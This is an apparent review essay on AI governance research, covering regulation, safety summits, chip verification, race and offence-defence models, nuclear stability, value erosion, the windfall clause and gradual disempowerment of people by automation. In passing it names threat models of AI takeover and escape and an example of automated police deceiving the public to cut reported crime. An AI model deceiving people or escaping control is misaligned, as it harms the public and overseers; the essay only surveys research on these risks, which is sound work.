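By 2024 the discussion had become more technical. *From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett and colleagues, examined how specific a regulator's demands should be. A regulator can set a principle, such as that systems should be safe and secure, or a rule, such as that developers must follow a named test protocol. Principles leave companies room to respond to new dangers but also to interpret them in their own favor, while rules are easier to check but go out of date. The paper recommended starting closer to principles and described when a regulator should become more prescriptive.

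The most important practical case was the European Union's AI Act, which began mainly as a law about uses, with stricter duties for those it classed as high-risk. In 2023 legislators argued until the last moment over how to cover general-purpose models, which have no single use. Governance researchers took an interest partly because of the Brussels effect, the tendency of companies to follow European rules elsewhere because running two versions of a product is expensive. After the Act passed, officials needed a code of practice to explain how developers could meet their duties. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair for drafting the part on the most capable models.

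Other work dealt with what this kind of regulation would miss. Many companies modify models that someone else trained, and GovAI researchers studied how the law should treat these companies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) predicted that controlling the development and spread of powerful models will get harder as more developers can build them, so society will have to learn to live with their effects. It proposed a cycle in which people identify a harm, work out how to avoid it, defend against it or repair the damage, and then put those measures into practice.

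An idea this broad could easily cover a shrinking tax base or employees' declining bargaining power, but the paper's main examples were election interference, terrorist cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. The regulation that the paper proposed to supplement was aimed at the same dangers.

### Summits, safety institutes and treaties

Researchers had long been interested in international governance, but their work on it became much more practical in November 2023, when the UK held the first global AI Safety Summit. Representatives of 28 countries discussed risks ranging from misinformation to a general loss of control over AI. The British government also created the first national AI Safety Institute (later the AI Security Institute), a public body that tests advanced models. GovAI staff wrote memos for British officials, and some worked temporarily in the responsible department.

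Researchers also designed many international bodies. Maas lists proposals for a shared laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, a worldwide cap on the compute used in training, and an organisation that would certify whether countries supervise AI properly. Members of that organisation could refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, so governments would lose trade by staying out. In 2024, Dennis, Clare and colleagues asked which parts of AI governance need international rules at all.

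Members of any treaty also need a way to detect cheating. Chips help here too, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on technical safety for most of its history, published a study of verification methods in 2024. In December 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, released a blueprint for several countries to develop advanced AI together. It released a paper on verifying chip manufacturing in April 2026.

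This work comes closer than anything else the field produced to a remedy for strategic structural risk, because rivals could trust a treaty that both sides could verify. Slow structural risk would need different agreements, such as the global tax system that Dafoe asked about in 2018. The nearest equivalent was research on benefit sharing, which looks for ways that countries without leading AI companies could gain from the technology. GovAI and the Oxford Martin group both published on it in 2025.

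### Where overviews of the field place slow risks

Maas's review, the most thorough map of the field up to 2023, divides research into three parts. The first covers the problem itself, including how soon advanced AI might arrive, how it could cause a catastrophe and what we can learn from history. The second covers who could act and what tools they have. The third consists of policy recommendations. Most of the substantive work belonged to the first part, and Maas found much less organised literature on detailed proposals.

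In a section on extreme risks, Maas lists scenarios in which AI leads to disaster. For one of them, the "gradual, irretrievable ceding of human power over the future to AI systems", Maas lists a single account, the first half of Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*. For disasters from a misaligned superintelligence or power-seeking AI, Maas lists about ten accounts and several critiques. A later passage on indirect dangers ends with a line for "other diffuse societal harms", which has one of the review's nearly 800 notes. It's striking that a technical researcher wrote the one named account of gradual loss, since technical researchers were supposedly leaving such matters to others.

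The comparison slightly understates the amount of relevant work, because a note can contain more than one reference and Maas mentions related subjects elsewhere, including inequality, effects on democracy and the erosion of values by competition. One historical entry, especially close to Dafoe's concern, covers research on how technology pushed states towards better or worse treatment of their people, with bronze working and chariots favouring autocracy and the industrial revolution favouring the opposite. But these entries are all in the part about understanding the problem.

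Maas's list of new policies consists of pauses in development, licences, safety practices for developers, controls on compute and data, new agencies, joint research projects, and international treaties and institutions. None of these categories concerns work, taxation or the dependence of governments on their citizens. The closest idea, which appears among the levers available to companies, is the windfall clause that O'Keefe, Dafoe and others proposed in 2020. Under this clause, a company would promise to give away part of its profits if AI made them extraordinarily large. This addresses the concentration of wealth but leaves people dependent on a company's promise.

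The LessWrong post is shorter and easier to check for this purpose, because it lists the dangers that worry governance researchers and then the work they do. It describes five dangers: a takeover by an uncontrollable AI agent, loss of control through automation, permanent totalitarian rule, war between great powers, and conflict among AI systems. The second is close to gradual disempowerment and, like Critch's story, starts with market pressure to automate. The automated systems pursue crude measures of what people want, such as clicks or quarterly profit, and together they become too complicated for anyone to understand. People can lose control this way even if none of the systems acts like an agent with its own plans. The post notes that this danger is harder to convey than a takeover.

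The work falls under four headings:

- **Strategy:** research on priorities, surveys of opinion and forecasts of AI progress.
- **Industry:** companies' decisions and internal structures, model evaluations, technical standards and publication norms.
- **Government:** legislation, compute governance and international agreements.
- **Field-building:** grants, media campaigns, outreach and training.

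As the post describes them, none of these lines of work deals specifically with loss of control through automation, though some could contribute. Strategy research might study it, and the European rules on high-risk uses can require a human to oversee certain automated decisions. But nothing on the list concerns the market pressure that drives the process. Automation is also missing from the areas the author says deserve more work, which include rules on training data and protection for whistleblowers. The post does predict that job losses and the automation of critical decisions will draw new interest groups into the debate, so its author expected people from outside the field to raise the subject.

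Two years later, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) set out about 400 research questions. Barnett and Scher worked at MIRI, which had shifted its focus to policy because it considered the technical problems unlikely to be solved in time. They name four core risks: loss of control, misuse, war, and authoritarianism or other harmful lock-in. Loss of control here means AI systems disempowering humanity while pursuing goals that conflict with human interests. This definition excludes a world in which every system obeys its owner but most people still lose their influence. Lock-in could include such a world, since it covers any lasting harmful conditions, but their example is a stable global dictatorship.

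Barnett and Scher organise the questions around four possible futures. In the one they favour, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them. In the others, the US government races to build superintelligence, private companies continue with little supervision, or great powers restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Competition is central to all four, so they give strategic structural risk plenty of attention, though they do not use the phrase as a category.

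They also single out 18 questions or groups of questions as especially important. These include how much compute advanced models will need, how to monitor chips during a halt, how to measure America's lead and how to reduce racing between nations. None is about what happens to people whose labour is no longer needed. They do not cite Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who had coined the term "gradual disempowerment" in a paper four months earlier.

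The omission makes sense on their assumptions. Barnett and Scher think superintelligence could arrive within years and that extinction is the default outcome, and someone who believes this has little reason to study long-term questions such as the tax base in 2045. They point out that their preferred policy, a halt, would also slow the disruption of society, so it would help somewhat with slow risks. Still, they rate the danger of harmful lock-in under a halt as medium and the other three dangers as low.

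### A count of GovAI's publications

Overviews can show which subjects people recognise, but they are a poor guide to how much work each receives. GovAI's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 allow a rough count because both include a full list of publications, reports and working papers. Excluding one duplicate, the lists contain 29 items for 2024 and 28 for 2025.

The table places each publication under one main subject. This is the heading under which GovAI's report discusses the publication or, if the report doesn't discuss it under a heading, the subject suggested by its title. Risk management and threat modelling form one group. A study of data-centre costs counts as compute, although GovAI discusses it under US policy.

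| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety practices, evaluations and threat estimates | 8 | 7 |
| Regulation and law | 7 | 4 |
| AI agents | 2 | 8 |
| Compute | 3 | 2 |
| International governance | 3 | 0 |
| Work, productivity and benefit sharing | 1 | 3 |
| Other, such as public opinion and general reports | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 28 |

Some of these numbers would change under another reasonable way of sorting the papers. For instance, two papers about compute thresholds count as regulation, and moving them would raise the compute counts to four and three. The zero for international governance in 2025 is partly a result of the sorting, since a paper on international benefit sharing is in the economic group and two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* are under "other".

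Any reasonable rule would give the same general picture. Regulation and companies' safety practices account for 26 of the 57 publications. Work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, grew fastest. Much of it deals with practical matters such as how to identify an agent, trace its actions to a user and repair the harm it does. One paper in this group, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), has a clear structural element because it is about dangers that arise when many AI systems interact. It also continues an interest Dafoe had pursued in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda that appears in GovAI's *Annual Report 2020*.

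None of the 57 titles is about people losing economic or political influence. The four economic papers measure which jobs and companies language models could affect, test how much AI speeds up legal work, and compare ways of sharing AI's benefits between countries. Economic subjects were more common in GovAI's shorter pieces, accounting for 3 of 20 in 2024 and 4 of 8 in 2025, including articles on income inequality and on how to share future wealth. Much of the increase probably came from GovAI hiring its first staff researcher on labour automation in 2023.

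The count is a limited measure of the field because it covers one organisation for two of the eight years, gives a short legal paper the same weight as a report by dozens of people, and includes works to which GovAI staff contributed only a little. GovAI also mentions more than 60 research outputs in its 2024 report but lists only 50 entries of all kinds. There seems to be no comparable count for CSET or the whole field. Given CSET's remit, adding its publications would probably increase the share of security research.

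Much of the field's work was never published. Maas estimated that the review captured at most about 70% of the research on many of its questions, and probably less, and *A summary of current work in AI governance* gives a similar warning about strategy research. Researchers may have privately circulated careful papers on slow structural risk, but the unpublished work that GovAI describes is largely advice to officials and companies about summits, safety frameworks and regulation, much like the published work. Private papers would also have been of little use to an economist or political scientist outside the field who wanted to do further work on the subject.

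## Did governance researchers study arms races and strategic instability?

Researchers in and around the AI governance field studied strategic structural risk, and some began years before Dafoe claimed the subject for the field in 2018. They built mathematical models of races, worked out when new technology helps attackers more than defenders, and examined how military AI could affect nuclear deterrence. Most of this work meets the test for dedicated study because it sets out a mechanism and its assumptions. Dafoe also extended the reasoning about races to slow losses, but few other researchers did.

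### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, presented an early model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

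A team gets 1 if it wins with a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the others. At an enmity of 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also causes a disaster slightly more often when it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), where no team can do better by changing its own safety level. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so half of these races end in disaster.

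Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own capability or knows every team's. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when µ = 1.

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

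The danger falls when there are fewer teams and less enmity between them. It also falls with a higher µ, because skill then matters more than risk-taking. Less obviously, the danger can rise when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, as does a leader that sees a rival close behind, and a team that knows neither has less reason to. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores for every major model, which moves them further from the safer case of ignorance.

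They advised building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They said secrecy about capabilities might also reduce the danger, but could get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs.

Other researchers modelled the race differently. *To regulate or not* (2019) spread it over many rounds of development, in which safe developers spend extra resources and move slowly, while unsafe ones move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) added a windfall clause to the 2013 model, and noted that the disaster in that model could be a very damaging accident from which society recovers, rather than extinction.

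### Rivals that can wait

In the 2013 model, teams choose a level of safety once and one of them wins. Real governments can also hold a technology back until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Dafoe, adds this option to a model of two states that race over many periods.

Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. Waiting is therefore safer, but the other state may win in the meantime. A state may even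 deploy early to win before a reckless rival causes a disaster.

In the model, making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and each deployment of the most powerful version available carries a 22% risk of disaster. Both states hold back, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. The chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4%. If engineers cut the 22% risk to 15%, both states decide that the powerful version is worth the risk at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 16%. These figures assume that the rivals settle on the safest equilibrium available to them. Once a technology is so safe that states would deploy it anyway, further safety improvements reduce the risk.

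This is a structural risk by the 2019 test because more careful engineering does not remove it and may increase it. It also gives technical researchers a reason to care whether anyone is working on the rivalry.

The paper's other main result is about states that fall behind. In the 2013 model, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, so a clear lead is safer than a close race. Stafford and colleagues found that this depends on how the trailing state responds. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that doesn't greatly mind losing waits until it has caught up. But a state that hates to lose and is only somewhat behind will deploy a technology it barely understands, because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, the danger falls, because it can then achieve the same performance more safely.

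The result matters for policies that try to preserve a lead, such as the American chip controls that the paper mentions. Whether a lead makes the world safer depends on the level of enmity and how capable the laggard remains, and there is no obvious way to measure whether enmity between Washington and Beijing is 0.3 or 0.6. The advice to reduce enmity is better supported, because doing so never increases the danger in either model. Stafford and colleagues found similar patterns with more than two states, with disasters that harm only the state responsible, and with a technology that never becomes perfectly safe.

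Some experimental evidence now supports the concern about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe development, so participants' taste for risk alone could not explain it. People in a laboratory game only roughly represent governments, but the experiment tests part of the theory on actual behaviour.

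In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager also modelled a possible remedy, a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions both sides gain by keeping the pact, so no outside authority has to enforce it.

### Attack and defence

Race models assume that winning brings a large advantage. Whether a technology also makes war more tempting depends partly on whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Many scholars of international relations think that when attack is easy, states fear one another more and have more reason to strike first.

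In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance between attack and defense changes when both sides invest more. They concluded that growth in investment tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later. The question applies to AI because AI can multiply what armies and hackers already have, such as drones or the ability to find flaws in software.

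Their model of cyberattacks shows why. Suppose a computer system contains ten flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each side finds one flaw, the attacker will have 0.9 usable flaws on average, because there is a one in ten chance that both found the same one. If each finds five, the attacker will have an average of 2.5. The average falls to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds all ten. The attacker can therefore expect to have flaws to use until the defender has found nearly all of them.

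A ground invasion works in a similar way. The defender has to spread its troops along the whole border, while the attacker can concentrate at a few points. In an example with ten points on the border, the attacker must outnumber the defender by two to one at a point to break through, and can usefully place at most one unit of force there. If each side has two units, 1.2 units of attacking force get through, but if each has five, none do. Garfinkel and Dafoe point to France's Maginot Line, fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of their cost. If both sides had had twice the resources, the defence might have done notably better.

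The cyber model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If automated tools led both sides to the same flaws, defenders would benefit sooner. If programmers added flaws faster than anyone could find them, the defender might never reach the part of the curve where it is safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They also doubted that the pattern applies to missile defence, though they thought it might apply to defence against drone swarms.

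Researchers took up this line of work. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) drew on it, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examined organisations that lag in cyber defence. These organisations often use their own custom software, so they can't rely entirely on large technology companies for protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats the question of how to steer the offence-defence balance towards safety as open, and cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology.

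Whether easier attacks make the world more dangerous is also disputed, and Garfinkel and Dafoe took no side. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence is expensive and wars are large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. A shift towards attackers could therefore leave states better or worse off, depending on how large the attackers' advantage already was.

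### Nuclear stability

The 2019 article that introduced structural risk used nuclear deterrence as its main example. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), founded in 1966 to study conflict and arms control, was already running a two-year project on how AI might affect nuclear deterrence.

The project's final report is *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020). Boulanin and colleagues collected data on what each nuclear-armed state was doing with AI, and held workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York with AI specialists and people who work on arms control and nuclear strategy. This method was very different from that of the race models.

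Some researchers assumed that armed forces would bring AI into nuclear systems slowly and steadily, as they usually do with new technology. AI could weaken or strengthen strategic stability. If a dominant power uses it to improve its nuclear forces, a weaker rival may lose confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. If the weaker power gains more from AI, the two may become more equally vulnerable, which would make the relationship more stable.

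AI could also do harm before any state deploys it. If a government believes that a rival's investment in AI, even outside nuclear weapons, will one day threaten its own ability to strike back, it might take steps that make war more likely. Boulanin and colleagues still found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering the use of nuclear weapons, because political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much. Their conclusion is more cautious than a reader of the 2019 article might expect, and it rests on limited evidence because governments had published little about their plans.

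Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for SIPRI (2025), studied how AI outside nuclear weapons could affect escalation. They noted that conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. The United States, for example, uses the same early-warning satellites to detect both kinds of attack. If a rival used AI to mount a cyberattack on a satellite that supports both, the victim might respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer called the effect of non-nuclear systems on escalation "relatively underexplored", so even this well-established subject had gaps seven years after Dafoe's agenda. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* reported that states generally agree on keeping nuclear decisions under human control but not on what that means.

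Whether AI governance researchers deserve credit for this work is debatable, because SIPRI is a peace research institute and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, not the narrow field's funders, paid for the project. But the two communities overlapped. The 14 contributors to the project's first volume, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), included Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Dafoe's 2020 essay relied on SIPRI for its account of nuclear danger. In this case, governance researchers could leave part of a problem to specialists who were in fact working on it.

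### What competition uses up

Races and arms build-ups can both be modelled as a contest in which two rivals spend money to win a prize worth 100. If they spend x and y, the first wins with probability x^r / (x^r + y^r). The exponent r measures how decisive a lead in spending is. At r = 0 each rival has an even chance whatever they spend, and as r rises a small lead matters more.

Each rival increases its spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected prize. When both spend x, an extra unit raises a rival's chance of winning by r/(4x) and its expected prize by 100r/(4x), which equals 1 when x = 25r. At r = 0.5, each rival spends 12.5 and has an expected gain of 37.5. At r = 2, each spends 50 and has an expected gain of zero. Each wins half the time in both cases, so the extra spending at r = 2 doesn't improve either rival's chance of winning.

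Neither side can stop alone. If both cut their spending to 12.5 while r stayed at 2, either could double its spending to 25, win 80% of the time and gain an average of 55 after subtracting its spending.

In the mild contest, a company with 60 to spend would have 47.5 left for everything else, but in the fierce one it would have only 10. It might give up safety testing, privacy, decent wages or anything else that does not help it win.

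Dafoe argued in his 2020 essay that if competition can make people sacrifice safety for performance, it can make them sacrifice any other value that reduces performance. He called this value erosion. Over a long period, the countries, companies or AI systems that survive could be those that gave up the most, and bad values could become permanent. This connects the two kinds of structural risk, because the pressure that shortens a safety test during a race could also reduce human influence over decades.

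One reader of the essay objected that competition often rewards safety, since parents and car buyers pay extra for it and manufacturers advertise it. This reader also thought privacy was a poor example, because much of the damage came from governments, which face little direct competition, and from consumers who willingly traded privacy for cheaper services. Another reader brought up seat belts, which carmakers took decades to fit as standard. The first reader replied that Ford had once offered them for $27 and only 2% of buyers had paid. The first reader did expect competition to make AI less safe, but only because an unsafe system endangers people who neither built nor bought it.

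Dafoe replied that he meant the safety of developers, and perhaps of the world, rather than of a product's buyers. He agreed that people will invest in safety where it helps them win. He therefore suggested thinking of safety as what remains once performance is accounted for, which competitors neglect because it does not help them compete. He also denied that the problem requires harm to outsiders. Whatever one rival does to raise its chance of winning lowers the other's, so both put too much into winning. The contest above supports this, because both rivals still waste 50 even though nobody outside is harmed.

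His reply answers the objection but makes the claim less informative. If "safety" means the part that doesn't help anyone win, competition will erode it almost by definition, and the important question is how large that part is, which may sometimes be small. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes expert comments that developers have their own reasons to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which would turn the public and regulators against them, and that developers could jointly own an insurance company and police one another through it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise cautions that competition doesn't always reduce safety, and that researchers have to establish its effects in each setting.

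Dafoe's distinction is more useful for studying slow losses than this exchange suggests. It fits his fear that AI could reverse the gains in wellbeing and liberty that followed the industrial revolution. Workers' welfare would no longer help anyone win, so competitors would neglect it. Researchers could study how far this has gone in a given industry or country by examining how much employers and governments still gain from the people they support.

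### Was value erosion followed up?

There seems to have been little direct research on value erosion. Dafoe set out the idea in notes dated July 2019 that he never formally published. *Value erosion*, an encyclopedia entry by MichaelA on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term in one sentence and recommends four works: Dafoe's notes, a 2004 essay by Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, and Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*. The last three came out before the notes, so they could not have built on them.

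Two later overviews take up the subject. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) begins with military and corporate races, then treats competition as a broader evolutionary process through which AI systems could become entrenched in society. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has a passage headed "value erosion", which warns that competition may lead people to hand more and more of society's functions to AI. It also notes that competition without coercion has historically done a great deal for human progress. For the term "value erosion", it still cites Dafoe's unpublished notes, six years after he wrote them. Both works cover many dangers, so neither is a dedicated study of this one.

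Dafoe still held the underlying view in 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours that new technology merely opens a door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". But the formal work he co-wrote on competition was about states and dangerous technology.

The existing race models would have needed substantial changes to describe a slow loss of values. They have a few players, a finish line and a disaster everyone can recognise, whereas a slow loss may involve thousands of firms, no winner and no agreed point at which the harm has happened. A researcher would also have to decide which values to include and how to tell whether people had lost them or had changed their minds. Economists and political scientists handle similar difficulties when they study inequality or the decline of democracies.

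### Why rivalry suited the field

Rivalry was easier for governance researchers to study because others had already developed the tools. Stafford and colleagues could start from decades of models of arms races and of companies competing for patents. Garfinkel and Dafoe borrowed functions that economists use to study conflict, and compared their results with older research on how many troops a country needs to hold a front. Researchers could also draw on history. *Safety Not Guaranteed* opens with the physicists who worried in 1942 that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Their project tested one three years later, partly because the United States had feared that Germany would build it first.

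Researchers also had a good reason to give rivalry priority. Dafoe argued in his 2022 handbook chapter that security competition between great powers can create existential risks and is "among the hardest dynamics to govern". A researcher who accepts this could reasonably study rivalry before wages.

The work also had readers in government. SIPRI recommended its 2020 report to decision makers in arms control, defence and foreign affairs, and the report proposed familiar remedies, such as sharing information about military AI and agreeing limits on its use in nuclear forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe rewrote their ideas as *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) for War on the Rocks, a site for national security professionals. Interest continued after the period's early models. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collected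 papers on rivalry between the United States and China commissioned by Perry World House, a university centre, and RAND, a policy research organisation. Researchers who study arms races can take their findings to defence and foreign ministries, which employ people to think about rivals, but it's much less clear which official would be responsible for a finding about value erosion.

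## Did governance researchers study the slow loss of human influence?

Before 2025, governance researchers studied the slow loss of human influence mostly as a problem of income. Several asked how people would live if AI did their work. Fewer asked, in one-off essays and papers, why a government would keep listening to people whose work it no longer needed. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, gave the fullest account in January 2025. None of them listed GovAI or CSET as an affiliation. Interest in the subject has grown since then, but very few people work on it.

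### Sharing the profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) was an early proposal for companies to give away part of their profits from AI. All six authors, including Dafoe and Garfinkel, worked at GovAI, and a longer report followed in 2020. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

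*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. The first $268 billion is exempt. The company owes 1% of the next $2.41 trillion, or about $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion, for a total of $488 billion. That is far more than any company now gives to charity. But shared equally among ten billion people, it would come to about $49 each a year, so it could not replace wages unless several companies owed far more or the money went to a small group.

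O'Keefe and colleagues hoped the clause would ease unemployment and inequality, for instance by paying for retraining. They also hoped it would keep society stable, because people whose living standards held up would be less likely to demand drastic political change. The proposal is therefore about income, and politics matters in it mainly because the payments might prevent unrest. Someone worried about human influence would want people to keep the ability to demand drastic change, whether or not they use it.

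The windfall clause proposal acknowledges that taxing the profits might be better. The clause's advantages are that a few companies are easier to persuade than a political majority, and that the money could cross borders. GovAI researchers returned to the idea in *Democratising AI* (2023), which treats sharing the profits as one of several meanings of "democratising" the technology. The paper again discusses the clause as a middle way between taxation and voluntary giving.

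### Democracy without workers

Garfinkel (2021) gave the political side of the problem its clearest early treatment in a personal blog post, *Is democracy a fad?* He pointed out that dictatorship had been the normal form of government for about five thousand years, while democracy had been spreading for about two hundred. Other trends have lasted two centuries and then reversed, including an earlier rise of democracy in Ancient Greece.

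Garfinkel then asked why democracy had spread, and borrowed Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's explanation, which rests on what elites stand to gain and lose. In a farming society the rich own land, which a popular government can easily divide up, so they resist giving poor people the vote. Factory owners have less to fear, because breaking up a car factory would ruin it, they can threaten to build the next one elsewhere, and they benefit from the schools that voters want. They also have more to lose by refusing reform, because city crowds can threaten the government, mass armies put weapons in ordinary people's hands, and unrest disrupts long supply chains.

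Widespread automation would undo most of this. Strikes and refusals to be conscripted have no force when nobody needs the workers or soldiers. Machines might put down protests more effectively than police. Many people would live on welfare payments and have good reason to demand more, while the rich would no longer profit from educating them. Garfinkel described the present as a valley between industrialisation and automation, in which democracy can grow. He estimated a roughly four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies.

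One reader thought the estimate was premature because Garfinkel had not checked how often trends that last two centuries continue much longer. The theory is also uncertain, and Garfinkel said that it leaves out culture and fails to explain many historical cases. But the essay is about political power, treats income as one of its causes, and works through a mechanism step by step. Garfinkel thanked Dafoe for conversations about the subject. Little in the essay depends on technical knowledge of AI, so other governance researchers could have tested its theory against the history of individual countries.

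That summer, the Princeton political scientist Carles Boix covered some of the same ground in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), which dealt with both income and power. He argued that AI could divide owners and highly skilled workers from everyone else, and that the resulting tensions could destabilise democracies. Boix was more hopeful than Garfinkel about rich democracies, because economic growth and capable governments might soften the effects. That hope depends on governments still wanting to respond, which Garfinkel doubted.

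### Income without work

Economists connected with the field meanwhile asked what should happen if wages collapsed. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, imagined a planner who tries to maximise total wellbeing while machines drive down the value of labour. The planner phases out work, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs, though existing welfare systems often push such people into work. Once wages have fallen far enough, people need income from benefits or a share of capital to avoid mass misery.

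Korinek and Juelfs allowed that work may have benefits beyond output, including friendships and political stability. In that case the planner would encourage people to keep working, though in the long run it might find better ways to provide the same benefits. A benevolent planner is a standard device in economics and helps identify good policies, but it removes Garfinkel's problem by assumption, because it cares about people however little they produce. The paper is about income and mentions political stability as one of several side effects of work.

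Two months later, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), who both worked at Cambridge research centres, discussed income and power together in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*. They described how a group could gradually gain control of the future as automation pushes labour's share of the economy towards zero. People could no longer trade work for income, and the few who own the AI systems would decide what happens. They asked researchers to compare remedies such as the windfall clause and wider ownership of companies and land, and to find out which institutions had produced fairer outcomes in earlier waves of automation.

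They also argued that competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice has. Japan's rulers largely eliminated firearms and kept a samurai-dominated order for over two hundred years, until the threat of Western colonisation forced them to take the weapons up again after 1853. But Clarke and Whittlestone attributed the risk of humans losing control of the future mainly to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. In their example, adapted from Christiano, automated police cut *reported* crime by suppressing complaints and deceiving the public. This loss of control is gradual, but better alignment would prevent much of it. Their paper surveyed five large areas in nine pages, so they called for research on the slow risks more than they did any.

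Income was the only one of these subjects to become a standing programme before 2025. GovAI was among Korinek's affiliations when Korinek and Juelfs presented their paper in March 2023. By November, Korinek was GovAI's lead on the economics of AI and was advising US senators in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (Korinek, 2023). On the first day of the British AI safety summit, Korinek told the senators that making AI systems safe was important "but not enough", and urged them to prepare for several scenarios because nobody could say how fast AI would change work. GovAI also hired a researcher on labour automation that year. Together, these amount to a small but lasting effort on displacement.

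Research on political power continued in separate papers. In 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed that AI might gradually damage economic and political structures until a shock made them collapse. The same year, Morgan MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe published *Anarchy as Architect* in a leading international relations journal. They argued that competition between states strongly affects how well states treat their people, and that a useful invention can leave people worse off if it makes unequal societies more competitive. Kulveit and colleagues quote their statement that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". *Anarchy as Architect* is a dedicated study of a slow structural mechanism by central figures in AI governance, and the closest published work to a sequel to Dafoe's notes on value erosion.

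### Why societies have served people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, in the sense that they mostly produce things people want, not that they are just. This is partly because people act deliberately to keep them that way, for example by voting, boycotting and striking. A larger but less visible reason is that none of these systems could run without people. If AI does the work instead, the deliberate acts lose much of their force and the systems no longer depend on people.

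Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and labour has received about 60% of national income for more than a century. Companies make coffee because people want coffee and have wages to buy it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other tasks, but AI could take over those as well.

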